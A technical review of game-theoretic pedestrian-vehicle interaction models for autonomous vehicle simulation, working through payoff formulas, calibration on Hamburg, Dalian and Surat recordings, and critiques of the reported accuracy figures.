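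One scene is limited evidence, but Johora and colleagues later compared simulations with and without the game at three sites. They fitted the plain social force model to each site and measured the share of a pedestrian's simulated path that overlapped with a car. With the game, this share fell from 3.1% to 1.3% in Hamburg, from 1.2% to 0.4% in a staged experiment in an Ohio car park, and from 3.6% to 3.0% on the crowded Dalian campus. Simulated pedestrians' positions were also closer to the recordings with the game at all three sites.

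The plain model moves only pedestrians, however, so the cars in those runs replayed their recorded paths. Some of the extra overlap may have occurred because these cars could not brake for a pedestrian who was a little late. In *An Agent-Based Model to Predict Pedestrians Trajectories with an Autonomous Vehicle*, Prédhumeau, Mancheva and colleagues (2021) also report that their extended model predicts pedestrians' paths better than the plain one.

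Even with the game, cars in the 2018 simulations braked and accelerated more sharply than real ones, and road users of all kinds kept larger distances than in the recordings. The later braking formula has both tendencies built in, since it makes the car brake hardest at the start and stop about 8 metres from the pedestrian.

### Telling a bad decision from bad execution

When a simulated encounter looks wrong, a builder should first check whether a game took place. In the 2018 simulations, cars averaged 2.2 times the speed of the recorded ones and pedestrians 1.7 times, so some road users passed each other without conflict where the real ones had to negotiate. Changing the payoffs could not have corrected that. Nor did the game cause the abrupt braking in one of the 2018 scenes, where the car stopped by reflex.

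If a game did take place, the next step is to compare the chosen action with what the real person did. Ahmed and colleagues describe an encounter in which two cars slow down for a group of four in both the recording and the simulation, but the simulated group takes a different path. The model made the right decision but executed it incorrectly. A builder can check this by skipping the game and giving the movement module the recorded decision. If the path is still wrong, the fault lies in the forces or the action equations; otherwise, the payoffs need work.

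A simulated pedestrian who wrongly waits and one who crosses too slowly may end up equally far from the recorded position, so measuring that distance does not show whether the decision or the movement was wrong. Johora and colleagues fitted the Hamburg payoffs to decisions they had read from the video, but they fitted the Dalian and Ohio payoffs to positions because the decisions were hard to extract by hand. The payoffs for those two sites may therefore be compensating for errors in movement.

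Execution also needs to be tested separately from the game. Kretz used oscillations to verify a computer implementation of the social force model. The theory predicts whether a pedestrian in front of a fixed obstacle will oscillate or settle, and if the simulated pedestrian behaves differently, the code contains an error.

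## Setting the payoffs from features of the situation

The payoffs for an encounter have to change with the situation, because a driver who stops for a pedestrian when driving at walking pace may not stop at 30 kilometres per hour. In GSFM, Johora and Müller start from ordinal values, which only rank the outcomes, and then add or subtract amounts for features such as the car's speed. The sizes of the ordinal values then matter as well as their order. If waiting is worth 3 to the pedestrian and passing behind the car is worth 2, a feature that adds more than 1 to the value of passing behind changes her choice from waiting to passing.

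In Johora and Müller's 2018 model, the additions to the payoffs depended on six yes-or-no factors, such as whether the car was following another and whether it had fewer than two interactions to handle. Johora and Müller did not publish the twelve amounts these factors determined, because they had too few recorded encounters to estimate them. They did publish the weights for their 2022 version, so someone building a simulation can copy it.

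### The nine candidate features

Johora and Müller started the 2022 version with nine features. They define each one but mostly don't explain what it means, so the last column below is this report's interpretation.

| Feature | Value | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Own speed | For a car, its current speed; for a pedestrian, 1 if she is walking fast | Reluctance to slow down |
| Competitor's speed | 1 if the other road user is slower than normal | The other is hesitating or has already slowed |
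| Active interactions | Number of interactions the car is dealing with | More people are waiting for the car to yield |
| Already stopped | 1 if the car is already stopping for someone else | Yielding again costs little |
| Following | 1 if the car is following another | The driver wants to keep up |
| Followed | 1 if another car is behind this one | There is less room to pass behind |
| Angle | A score from 1 to 8 | How directly the road user is in the other's way |
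| Distance shortfall | 8 metres minus the distance, if they are closer than that | The car is too close to stop |
| Times given way | Number of times the car has yielded | The driver is losing patience |

Angle depends on how many degrees a road user is off the other's heading. It is 8 up to 16 degrees, 7 up to 42, 6 up to 65, 5 up to 90, and 1 beyond that. The two road users usually have different scores. If a car is 15 metres up the road and a pedestrian is walking straight towards its path from 4 metres away, she is 15 degrees off the car's heading and scores 8, while the car is 75 degrees off hers and scores 5.

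Statistical selection removed the features "following" and "followed". It kept "times given way", but Johora and Müller left that feature out of the payoffs and plan to add it later. Their lists of fitted parameters don't include speeds for "fast" and "slower than normal", so anyone implementing the model has to choose them.

### The calibrated payoffs

The car's payoff comes first in each cell.

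| | Pedestrian continues | Pedestrian decelerates | Pedestrian deviates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Car continues** | −100, −100 | *G*, *W* | *G*, *B* |
| **Car decelerates** | *Y*, 4 | −50, −50 | *Y*, *D* |

With the fitted weights filled in, the five letters stand for these sums:

- **Car goes:** *G* = 11 × own speed − 11 × competitor's speed + distance shortfall − Angle (only if Angle is 7 or 8)
- **Car yields:** *Y* = 3 × active interactions + 2 × already stopped + Angle (only if Angle is 5 or more)
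- **Pedestrian waits:** *W* = 3 − own speed
- **Pedestrian passes behind a car that continues:** *B* = 2 + own speed + (8 − Angle, only if Angle is 6 or less)
- **Pedestrian passes behind a car that decelerates:** *D* = 8 − Angle if Angle is 6 or less, otherwise 0

Angle means the car's score in the first two formulas and the pedestrian's in the last two.

Two of the ordinal values differ importantly from those of 2018. Waiting now starts out better for the pedestrian than passing behind a moving car (3 versus 2), so she can wait for a car that continues, which she never did in the bare 2018 matrix. When both sides slow down, each now gets −50 instead of 0. Continuing is therefore the car's best response to a waiting pedestrian at any speed, and decelerating is no longer a dominant strategy. If both sides chose at the same time, "the car goes and she waits" could be an equilibrium even when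 the car prefers to yield. When the car chooses first, it takes the larger of *G* and *Y*, because the pedestrian always avoids the cells with −100 and −50.

Her own decision comes down to a few rules:

- If the car continues and she is within 42 degrees of its heading, she waits, unless she is walking fast. Then passing behind is worth 3 and waiting only 2.
- If the car continues and she is further off its heading, she passes behind it.
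- If the car decelerates, she continues, unless her Angle is 1. In that case the car has already gone past her, and passing behind it is worth 7 instead of 4.

The simulated pedestrian's payoffs do not include the car's speed or distance. These affect her only through the car's decision, so if the car continues, she is as willing to wait when it is travelling at 10 kilometres per hour as when it is travelling at 50.

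### A worked example

The car and pedestrian above have scores of 5 and 8. The car has one active interaction and is not stopping for anyone else, the distance is more than 8 metres, and the pedestrian is walking at a normal speed. If *v* is the car's speed, *G* is 11*v* and *Y* is 3 + 5 = 8. The car continues if *v* is above 8/11, or about 0.73.

At *v* = 0.5, the car gets 5.5 from continuing and 8 from decelerating, so it decelerates. The pedestrian continues because that gives her 4, while passing behind gives her 0 and waiting gives her −50. At *v* = 1, the car gets 11 from continuing, so it drives on. The pedestrian waits because that gives her 3, while passing behind gives her 2 and continuing gives her −100.

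If the pedestrian is slower than normal, *G* drops by 11 and the threshold rises to 19/11, or about 1.73, so drivers in the model yield more readily to someone who is hesitating. The Hamburg recordings show an effect in the same direction, but they don't show whether the drivers were being courteous or had started to brake before the pedestrian slowed.

These speeds appear to be in metres per half-second step. Johora and Müller don't say so, but they report speed differences in "ms^−0.5", which would fit the half-second steps of the Hamburg recordings. The average speeds in their 2018 paper support this reading. Real pedestrians averaged 0.502 and real cars 1.27, which would be 1.0 and 2.5 metres per second. An average of 0.5 metres per second would be implausibly slow for pedestrians.

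The table converts the thresholds on that assumption. Each row changes only what it names.

| Situation | *G* | *Y* | Car continues above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 11*v* | 8 | 0.73 (5.2 km/h) |
| Pedestrian slower than normal | 11*v* − 11 | 8 | 1.73 (12.4 km/h) |
| Two active interactions | 11*v* | 11 | 1.00 (7.2 km/h) |
| Two active interactions, already stopping for one | 11*v* | 13 | 1.18 (8.5 km/h) |
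| Car 5 metres away | 11*v* + 3 | 8 | 0.45 (3.3 km/h) |

Entering speeds in metres per second instead of metres per half-second step doubles the speed term, enough to change ordinary decisions. At the average Hamburg speed of 1.27 metres per step, a car facing a slow pedestrian gets a payoff of about 3 from continuing, and it yields. With 2.54 entered instead, the payoff is about 17 and the car drives on. The unit also affects which conflicts the program finds. If speeds are per half-second step, the factor of nine projects positions 4.5 seconds ahead instead of nine. The car and pedestrian in the earlier example of a missed conflict would then be about 7.8 metres apart, just close enough for the program to find the conflict.

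All the thresholds in the table are below 13 kilometres per hour. At 30 kilometres per hour, *G* is about 46 in the example, and the car would need 14 active interactions before it yielded. Simulated cars at ordinary street speeds will therefore almost never stop for pedestrians except under the emergency rule, and pedestrians will expect an AV at that speed to drive on. The Hamburg cars averaged about 9 kilometres per hour, so the recordings provide little evidence of how drivers behave at 30. To test an AV at that speed, a builder needs to refit the weights and may also need to replace the linear effect of speed.

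Some of the signs also depend on the place. In Hamburg, a car already stopping for one person was more likely to yield to another, but on the Dalian campus it was less likely to. Johora and Müller therefore reversed the sign of "already stopped" for Dalian. When Johora and colleagues later fitted one set of formulas to both places, the Dalian weights for active interactions and "already stopped" were 0, while the weight of Angle rose from 1 to 6.6. With those weights, the number of people waiting no longer influences the driver.

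### Adding features for groups

Ahmed and colleagues used eleven factors, two of them specific to groups. The first, whether the pedestrian belongs to a group, changes the car's payoffs for continuing and decelerating and the pedestrian's payoffs for continuing and deviating. The second, whether the group's leader has stopped to wait for the rest, changes only the car's payoff for continuing.

In their example, six people are walking in two clusters of three. The leader loses sight of the last member and waits for the others before crossing, and a car arrives. The payoffs after all the additions are:

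| | Group continues | Group decelerates | Group deviates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Car continues** | −100, −100 | 14, 2 | 14, −16 |
| **Car decelerates** | 3, 3 | −50, −50 | 3, −20 |

The group waits if the car continues and crosses if the car decelerates. The car gets 14 for continuing and 3 for decelerating, so it continues. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the waiting leader, but they don't publish the weights, so nobody can check how much of the 14 comes from that factor.

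A standing leader is also slower than normal, which would lower the car's payoff for continuing by 11 in the 2022 formulas. Anyone combining the two models needs to distinguish a pedestrian waiting for a gap from one waiting for friends, or the two features will have opposite effects on the driver's decision. A real driver has to use posture and gaze to tell them apart, and neither model represents these.

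The probability that a group of three or more splits rises linearly with its size and does not depend on the payoffs. Ahmed and colleagues have not yet fitted this relationship to recordings. They include a random amount in the car's payoff for continuing, to represent uncertainty in how people drive. This gives a tester some variation between runs, which the 2022 formulas lack.

In 20 recorded scenes, adding groups reduced the average deviation of pedestrians' paths from the recordings by about a quarter but increased the deviation of cars' paths by about 6%. The version with groups also included forces that hold members together, so the new payoffs may have contributed little to the improvement.

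### Payoffs from risk and waiting time

In 2019, Wu and colleagues published a different method that uses no ordinal values. *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* (Kalantari, Yang and colleagues, 2023) adopted it as a baseline, partly because few game-theoretic models state their payoffs explicitly. The method uses two quantities to set the payoffs. The first is risk, *k*, which is 1 divided by the time to arrival (TTA), so a car 4 seconds away has a risk of 0.25 and a car 2 seconds away has a risk of 0.5. The second is the time each side gains or loses. Here *t*c is the car's time to the crossing and *t*p is the time the pedestrian needs to cross. The version below is from *Modelling vehicle-pedestrian interactions at unsignalised locations employing game-theoretic models* (Kalantari, 2023) and gives the car's payoff first.

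| | Pedestrian passes | Pedestrian waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Car passes** | −*k* − *ac*·*t*c, −*k* − *ac*·*t*p | *k* + *a*·*t*c, *k* − *a*·*t*p |
| **Car waits** | *k* − *a*·*t*c, *k* + *a*·*t*p | *k* − *a*·*t*c, *k* − *a*·*t*p |

The weight *a* converts time into payoff, and *c* increases the loss when both sides set off and one has to brake. This is again a game of Chicken. In its mixed equilibrium, the pedestrian passes with this probability:

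2*a*·*t*c / (2*k* + (1 + *c*)*a*·*t*c)

If *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 1, the pedestrian passes with a probability of 33% when the car is 1 second away, 82% at 3 seconds and 95% at 6 seconds. The probability correctly rises with the gap, since people cross more readily in longer gaps. But if she needs 3 seconds to cross, the car also passes with a probability of 82% at a TTA of 3 seconds. A simulator that drew the two actions independently would send both forward in 67% of such encounters.

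This happens because the table has no crash penalty like GSFM's −100. When both sides pass, each loses only the equivalent of a few seconds, as if the worst result were sudden braking. Kalantari and colleagues avoid the problem by using only the pedestrian's probability of passing first. A simulation builder who needs actions for both sides has to add a crash penalty or let one side respond to the other.

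The weight *a* also depends on how long the pedestrian has waited in total, *t*:

*a* = α / (1 + e^(δ(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here α is the largest value the weight can take, δ sets how quickly it falls, and *t*₀ is how long the pedestrian tolerates waiting. Earlier research usually puts *t*₀ at 40 to 60 seconds. With a δ of 0.05 and a *t*₀ of 50 seconds, the weight is 73% of its maximum after 30 seconds and 27% after 70. A lower weight makes the pedestrian less likely to cross, so in this version pedestrians become more cautious the longer they wait.

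Wu and colleagues had assumed the opposite. The difference comes from what each team measured. Kalantari and colleagues counted waiting time from the end of the previous trial in their experiment, while most field studies count the time a person spends at the kerb looking for a gap. The second measure is the natural one for a street simulation, so a builder should check the sign of the experiment's waiting-time effect against recordings before copying it.

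### Adding right of way

Wu's payoffs are the same at a zebra crossing and on an open stretch of road. Kalantari and colleagues changed them in five ways:

- A road user who waits no longer gets *k*.
- A road user without right of way has a risk of *nk* instead of *k*, where *n* is at least 1, and it counts against passing even when the other side waits.
- A road user who waits while the other passes loses both times, *t*c + *t*p.
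- If both wait, each loses its own time multiplied by *m*, to discourage a standoff.
- A pedestrian who passes in front of a waiting car gains the car's time instead of her own.

At a zebra crossing, where the pedestrian has priority, the payoffs become:

| | Pedestrian passes | Pedestrian waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Car passes** | −*nk* − *ac*·*t*c, −*k* − *ac*·*t*p | −*nk* + *a*·*t*c, −*a*(*t*c + *t*p) |
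| **Car waits** | −*a*(*t*c + *t*p), *k* + *a*·*t*c | −*am*·*t*c, −*am*·*t*p |

Kalantari and colleagues give the car priority at an unmarked crossing. The car's payoff for passing while the pedestrian waits rises to *k* + *a*·*t*c, and the pedestrian's payoff for passing while the car waits falls to −*nk* + *a*·*t*c. When both pass, the factor *n* applies to the pedestrian's payoff instead of the car's.

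In the mixed equilibrium, the pedestrian is less likely to pass where they have right of way, even though each change to the payoffs looks sensible in its own cell. With both times at 3 seconds, *a* = 0.5, *c* = 2, and *n* and *m* both 1.2, the pedestrian passes with a probability of 88% at the zebra crossing and 92% at the unmarked one. As in the plain game of Chicken, each side's probability depends only on the other side's payoffs. Taking priority away from the car makes passing less attractive to the driver, so the pedestrian has to pass less often to keep the driver indifferent.

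Other parameter values do not fix this. In what follows, *A* stands for *a*·*t*c(1 + *m*) and *B* for *a*(*c*·*t*c − *t*p + *m*·*t*c), which is positive unless the car is very close. Kalantari and colleagues' formulas give a probability of (*A* − *nk*)/*B* at the zebra crossing and (*A* + *k*)/(*B* + 2*k*) at the unmarked one. If the value for the zebra crossing is a valid probability, *A* is at most *B* + *nk*. Since *n* is at least 1, the probability at the unmarked crossing is then at least as high as at the zebra crossing.

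Kalantari and colleagues call the dependence on the opponent's payoffs a limitation of the mixed equilibrium. They get much better predictions from the same table with a different solution method, covered later. Backward induction with the car leading does not help either, because the car in the example gets 1.1 from passing at the zebra crossing and −3 from waiting, so it passes. It would yield only if *n* were above 13.5, but Kalantari and colleagues allowed values only up to 1.4.

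The standoff penalty has a smaller flaw. They wanted *m* to be able to make a standoff worse than letting the other side go, but *m* would have to exceed 2 to do this for both sides, and they also limited it to 1.4.

Other models give priority its own payoff term. *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adds a safety payoff with weight β to a traffic-rule payoff with weight 1 − β. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) adds payoffs for safety, travel time and traffic rules, with a higher traffic-rule constant for the vehicle going straight. Both papers cover only vehicles. A separate term is easier to interpret and to switch off, but in a mixed equilibrium it would still affect the outcome through the other player's behaviour.

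### Choosing between the recipes

| | GSFM (2022) | Wu and colleagues | Kalantari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | Speed, distance, angles, counts | TTA, crossing time, waiting time | The same, plus right of way |
| **Fitted payoff parameters** | 6 weights | 3 (α, δ, *c*) | 5 (adds *n*, *m*) |
| **Solution method** | Car leads | Mixed equilibrium | Mixed equilibrium or a behavioural model |

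Counting parameters understates the difference in complexity, because GSFM also needs four boundaries between angle bands, two speed limits and the 8-metre distance. The later version by Johora and colleagues fits ten game parameters, including some of the limits on Angle. But Kalantari and colleagues fitted their three or five parameters separately to each of 32 pairs of people, so a builder who wants one typical pedestrian has to choose one of the 32 sets or average them.

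GSFM's payoffs have no unit because they add a speed in metres per step to a count of people and an angle score. They are still fairly easy to interpret, since every feature can be converted into a speed. One more active interaction raises the speed at which the car still yields by 3/11 of a metre per step, or about 2 km/h, and a slow pedestrian raises it by 7.2 km/h.

The units in Wu's payoffs are inconsistent, although the payoffs look more physical. Risk is in units of 1 per second, so *a* would need to be in 1 per second squared for the two parts of the payoff to have the same unit, but Kalantari lists it as 1 per second. Fitting *a* to data hides this mismatch but doesn't make the total meaningful. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) avoids the problem by expressing every payoff in seconds.

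A more basic difference is what the models score. GSFM and Wu's model both score the situation at the start of the game, while Ezzati Amini's model predicts the outcome of each pair of actions and scores that in three layers. The safety layer subtracts 1 if the predicted risk of a conflict exceeds a threshold, the travel layer subtracts for detours and braking, and the social layer covers group size, the lane the pedestrian is approaching and who has right of way. Deviating left can therefore have a different payoff from deviating right in the same situation. However, the simulator has to project both road users' paths for every combination of actions before it can fill in the matrix, and any error in those projections carries over into the payoffs.

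## Fitting the payoffs to recorded traffic and checking the result

The weights in GSFM's payoffs come from a half-hour video of one street by Bergedorf station in Hamburg. It contains 1,115 pedestrians and 331 vehicles, with their positions every half second. Johora and Müller picked out 104 scenes in which pedestrians and cars had to settle who went first. They used 66% of the scenes for fitting and held out the rest to check the result.

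They fitted the model in two rounds. In the first, they adjusted the movement parameters, such as the strength of the forces and the critical distance of 8 metres, until the simulated positions were as close as possible to the recorded ones. In the second, they adjusted the payoffs to make the simulated decisions match the recorded ones. They don't say how the road users made decisions in the first round, before they had fitted the payoffs. If many of those decisions were wrong, the fitted movement parameters may partly compensate for them. A builder can avoid this by giving the simulated road users their recorded decisions in the first round.

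### Choosing the features

Johora and Müller narrowed their nine candidate features by backward elimination. They fitted a logit model with all nine, removed the feature with the highest p-value, refitted the model, and repeated this until the remaining p-values were below 0.09. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as strong as the observed one if the feature made no difference.

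The table gives the results for cars. A positive coefficient means that the feature makes the driver more likely to yield, and the next column gives the factor by which the feature multiplies the odds of yielding. The last two columns compare the logit model with the payoffs Johora and Müller later fitted. Both columns divide each weight by the weight of the car's own speed, ignoring signs.

| Feature | Logit coefficient | Odds of yielding multiplied by | Relative weight, logit | Relative weight, payoffs |
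|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own speed | −0.64 | 0.53 | 1 | 1 |
| Competitor slower than normal | 0.59 | 1.8 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Each active interaction | 0.24 | 1.3 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Already stopped | 1.71 | 5.5 | 2.7 | 0.18 |
| Each point of Angle | 0.07 | 1.07 | 0.11 | 0.09 or 0.18 |
| Each metre of distance shortfall | −0.06 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Each time given way | −0.36 | 0.70 | 0.56 | not used |

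The two methods agree well on most features, but not on "already stopped". Assuming both use the same unit of speed, a driver who is already stopping for someone will yield at a speed about 19 km/h higher than otherwise in the logit model, but only 1.3 km/h higher with the payoffs. This may be because a car already stopping is usually slow, so the speed term alone makes it yield and the extra weight for "already stopped" rarely changes the decision. Using the payoffs for faster traffic would lose most of an effect that was strong in the recordings.

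Angle had a p-value of 0.27 and should have been eliminated, but Johora and Müller kept it because it made the model more accurate. They don't say which scenes they used to judge accuracy. If they used the held-out scenes, those scenes are no longer an independent check.

For pedestrians, the logit model compares decelerating (waiting) and deviating (passing behind the car) with continuing. A slow car has the strongest effect, cutting the odds of waiting rather than continuing to about a tenth, and the odds of passing behind rather than continuing to about a quarter. This makes sense, but the pedestrian's payoffs don't include the car's speed. Walking fast favours waiting over passing behind in the logit model, but the reverse in the game's payoffs.

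The pedestrian coefficients may be unreliable. "Already stopped" and "competitor slower than normal" are both yes-or-no features, but their standard errors are 0.05 and 0.63. A gap this large is hardly possible in one set of decisions unless the regression coded the features differently or the published table has mislabelled rows. Anyone who wants to use these coefficients should re-estimate them from the recordings.

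### Searching for the weights

Johora and Müller fitted the six payoff weights with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. The algorithm starts with random sets of weights, runs the simulation with each set and scores the results. It then mixes values from the better sets to produce new ones, adding a few random changes to avoid settling on a solution too early, and repeats the cycle with the new sets.

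Each road user scores 1 if its simulated action matches the recorded one and −1 if it doesn't. The algorithm averages these scores within each scene and then across scenes, so each road user's score counts for more in a scene with two road users than in a crowded one.

This score changes only when a decision changes, and the fitting scenes contain 72 car decisions, so many different sets of weights must get the same score. Multiplying all six weights by ten, for example, would not change any decision, because the car only compares two sums of these weights. The weight of 11 for speed is therefore meaningful only as a ratio to the other weights, and Johora and Müller give no margin of error for these ratios.

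All six weights are also in the car's payoffs. The pedestrian's payoffs contain only numbers that Johora and Müller set by judgement, such as the 3 for waiting and the 2 for passing behind. The search could therefore change what pedestrians did only by changing what cars did, although the fitting scenes contain 140 pedestrian decisions that could have been used to set the pedestrian's payoffs directly. Johora and colleagues later fitted two pedestrian parameters, one for walking fast and one for the angle at which the pedestrian deviates.

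### How often the decisions were right

On the held-out scenes, Johora and Müller report an accuracy of 88.4% for cars and 84.5% for pedestrians, and call the results satisfactory. Their published decision tables allow a comparison with a constant guess, which always predicts the most common action in the fitting scenes ("decelerate" for cars and "continue" for pedestrians).

| | Model | Constant guess |
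|---|---|---|
| Cars, fitting scenes | 65 of 72 (90.3%) | 54 of 72 (75.0%) |
| Cars, held-out scenes | 38 of 43 (88.4%) | 36 of 43 (83.7%) |
| Pedestrians, fitting scenes | 113 of 140 (80.7%) | 103 of 140 (73.6%) |
| Pedestrians, held-out scenes | 49 of 58 (84.5%) | 52 of 58 (89.7%) |

On the held-out scenes, the model predicts two more car decisions correctly than the constant guess does, but three fewer pedestrian decisions. The model's pedestrian accuracy is higher on the held-out scenes than on the fitting scenes, but the held-out scenes were easier because a larger share of their pedestrians kept walking. The constant guess's pedestrian accuracy rose by far more than the model's.

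Neither difference is large enough to show whether the model or the guess is better. Among the cars, the model was right and the guess wrong 6 times, and the reverse was true 4 times. Among the pedestrians, the counts were 3 and 6. These differences could easily be chance, especially as the decisions are not independent. A simulated car that wrongly drives on will also make its pedestrians wrongly wait, so one mistake can appear in both tables.

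The full table for the held-out pedestrians gives a better idea of what the model can do.

| | Really continued | Really decelerated | Really deviated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulated: continue** | 46 | 1 | 0 |
| **Simulated: decelerate** | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| **Simulated: deviate** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the scenes used for checking, the model never predicted "deviate", but these included only two real cases, too few to judge it by. In the fitting scenes, it correctly predicted only 4 of the 21 pedestrians who deviated, and predicted that 13 of the other 17 would continue. This is because, under the model's payoffs, a pedestrian almost never deviates when the car yields, whereas real people also walk behind cars that are slowing down. Changing the weights in the car's payoffs could not have fixed this.

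The problem would have been visible in the model's recall, which is the share of people who took an action for whom the model predicted that action. For the held-out pedestrians, recall is 88% for continuing, 75% for decelerating and 0% for deviating. Balanced accuracy, the average of these three figures, is 54%. The constant guess scores 33% because it always gets one action right and the other two wrong.

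Cohen's kappa also corrects for one action being much more common than others. It measures how far the agreement exceeds what the model would get if it kept its overall mix of actions but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a model that always predicts the same action. Calculated from the published tables, it is about 0.40 for the held-out pedestrians and 0.64 for the held-out cars.

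So the model does contain information that the constant guess lacks. If decelerating and deviating both count as letting the car go first, the model identified 5 of the 6 pedestrians who did so, but it also raised false alarms by predicting the same for 6 of the 52 who continued. A simulator in which every pedestrian kept walking would be more accurate but of little use. The false alarms still matter for testing an AV, because each is a pedestrian who waits in the simulation but kept walking in Hamburg, which makes the test easier than real traffic.

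The simulated positions are further from the recordings than one might expect from the decision accuracy. Across all 104 scenes, including those used for fitting, the average error was 4.6 metres for cars and 1.7 metres for pedestrians. At the average speed of the Hamburg cars, 4.6 metres is about 1.8 seconds of driving. If most of that error lies along the road, it could turn a near miss into a comfortable gap, so these simulations cannot support claims about post-encroachment time (PET) even where the decisions are right.

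### Moving the model to Dalian

Johora and Müller next applied the Hamburg model to 37 scenes from the campus in Dalian, where cars meet much larger crowds. The scenes come from 28 short clips of a roundabout and an intersection. With the Hamburg payoffs, the position errors were much larger than in Hamburg. Johora and Müller then rewrote the payoffs to reflect what they saw in the Dalian recordings, and the errors fell by about a third.

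| Average position error | Hamburg | Dalian, Hamburg payoffs | Dalian, rewritten payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 4.6 m | 6.9 m | 4.8 m |
| Pedestrians | 1.7 m | 5.6 m | 3.7 m |

Johora and Müller changed much more than the weights. Besides reversing the sign of "already stopped", they removed the competitor's speed from the payoffs, replaced the distance shortfall with separate distance features for cars and pedestrians, and made the car more likely to drive on when the pedestrian was off to one side. They also shortened the view range and the critical distance, and turned off emergency stopping. Because they made all these changes at once, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the game.

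They conclude that a model can be adapted to a new place with reasonable effort. But they based the changes on the same 37 scenes they used to score the result, so the lower errors show only that the new formulas can describe these scenes. They could easily have rewritten the payoffs using the roundabout clips and scored them on the intersection clips, or the other way round. Only the first transfer, which left the Hamburg payoffs unchanged, tested the model on new data, and the average error for pedestrians more than tripled.

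The errors behind that average were very uneven. The standard deviation for pedestrians was 9.5 metres before the rewriting, so a few of them must have ended up very far from their recorded paths. It fell to 1.7 metres afterwards, and removing those failures may account for much of the improvement. The average deviation in pedestrians' speeds rose slightly, from 0.26 to 0.28 metres per half-second step. Johora and Müller give no decision table for Dalian, which would have shown whether the simulated people also made better choices.

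Johora and colleagues later replaced the hand-made changes with a single set of formulas, which they fitted separately to Hamburg, Dalian and the Ohio car park. To allow for differences between people, they fitted parameters to each pedestrian individually while everyone else followed their recorded paths, sorted pedestrians with similar parameters into two or three groups, and then fitted the parameters again for each group. In the better of their two main variants, this grouping reduced pedestrians' average position error by 1% in Hamburg, 5% in Ohio and 9% in Dalian.

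Even these gains are probably overstated, because Johora and colleagues assigned each pedestrian to a group based on the same path they then tried to reproduce, and they mention no held-out scenes. In a new simulation, a pedestrian's group is unknown, so the builder has to draw one at random. Random draws are still useful for varying the pedestrians an AV meets, but they won't reproduce a given person's path more accurately.

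### A neural network on the same streets

In *Trajectory Modelling in Shared Spaces*, Cheng, Johora and colleagues ran GSFM and a deep-learning model on 67 scenes from Hamburg and 22 from Dalian, none of which had been used to fit either model. The deep-learning model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a sequence step by step. At each step it receives a person's position and a measure of how likely they are to collide with others nearby. A clustering method identifies people walking together so that their closeness doesn't count as a collision risk.

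Both models received the first six positions of each path, or three seconds, and predicted the rest. GSFM was not given the end of the recorded path, so it estimated each person's goal from their heading and average speed. This makes the comparison much closer to real use than a test in which the simulator is given everyone's destination.

In Hamburg, the network's positions were closer to the recordings than GSFM's for about the first 25 steps, or 12.5 seconds, but after that its errors grew faster. In Dalian, where the scenes were shorter, the network was clearly better on every measure. Most single crossings take less than 12.5 seconds, so on these recordings the network is the better model for predicting one pedestrian's path across one street.

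In the example scenes, though, GSFM's car behaved more safely than the network's. In one Hamburg scene, both models correctly had the pedestrians cross first, but the network's car drove so aggressively that it nearly hit them. In a crowded Dalian scene, the network sent the car along a path no real car would take, and the pedestrians had to walk around it, whereas GSFM slowed the car. GSFM's weakness was that it produced straight paths at similar speeds and could not reproduce the movements of people who changed direction.

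Cheng and colleagues list collision-free paths among GSFM's strengths, but they judged this from selected scenes and did not count collisions. Johora and colleagues later measured some overlap between pedestrians and cars in all three places. The comparison also lacks a simple baseline, such as everyone continuing in a straight line at their current speed, so it is hard to tell how much either model had learned about how people interact.

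### A second game model of the same street

Ezzati Amini and colleagues also built a leader-follower game from recordings of a street in Bergedorf, probably the same half hour of video. They published it as *A game-theoretic approach for modelling pedestrian-vehicle conflict resolutions in uncontrolled traffic environments* (2024), and an earlier manuscript in Ezzati Amini's thesis gives the details. They used a second half-hour video from a six-lane road in Surat, India, where pedestrians mostly met motorcycles and three-wheelers.

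To find conflicts, they drew a straight line from each road user's starting point to their destination. They counted a conflict when two lines crossed and both road users would have reached the crossing point within 3 seconds of each other. This gave 120 conflicts in Hamburg and 158 in Surat. They then labelled each road user's action by hand as continuing, decelerating, or deviating left or right. Cars, unlike motorcycles and three-wheelers, could not deviate. If someone took several actions in a row, only the last one counted, so a pedestrian who hesitated and then crossed is recorded only as crossing.

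They fitted the weights to 70% of the conflicts by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the recorded choices most probable. Unlike a count of matching decisions, this method uses the probability the model assigns to each action, and it gives a standard error for every weight. The weight for having to slow down was 1.13 in Hamburg (standard error 0.54) and 3.36 in Surat (standard error 0.26). The higher weight in Surat is consistent with drivers there yielding in only about 12% of conflicts.

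The manuscript reports an accuracy of 95.8% for Hamburg and 95.7% for Surat, but these figures are misleading. For each encounter, the model picks one pair of actions from 8 possible pairs in Hamburg, or from 16 in Surat, where both sides can deviate. The reported accuracy counts every pair separately, so a wrong prediction is still scored as correct on all the pairs that neither the model nor the people chose. A model that was wrong every time would therefore have an accuracy of 75% in Hamburg (6 of 8 pairs) and 87.5% in Surat (14 of 16).

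The share of encounters for which the model picked the right pair is much lower, at 60 of 72 in Hamburg (83.3%) and 54 of 82 in Surat (65.9%), which the manuscript reports as "sensitivity". Each conflict is probably counted twice, because the researchers played each game once with each side leading, and 30% of the 120 Hamburg conflicts is 36, half of 72.

Predicting both actions correctly is harder than predicting one, so 83.3% is a respectable result next to GSFM's separate figures for cars and pedestrians. But the manuscript doesn't include the frequency of each pair, so readers can't calculate how accurate it would be to always guess the same pair. The encounters for the two models were also selected by different rules, so the results aren't directly comparable even on the same street.

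Ezzati Amini and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing the leader. Their model fitted the Hamburg recordings best when the leader was whoever reacted first, and worst when it was always the car. It fitted the Surat recordings best when the vehicle led. The Hamburg result conflicts with Johora and colleagues' finding that the car should lead, which suggests that the best choice of leader depends on the rest of the model. Reaction order is also hard to use in a simulator, because the simulator has to set the leader before anyone has reacted.

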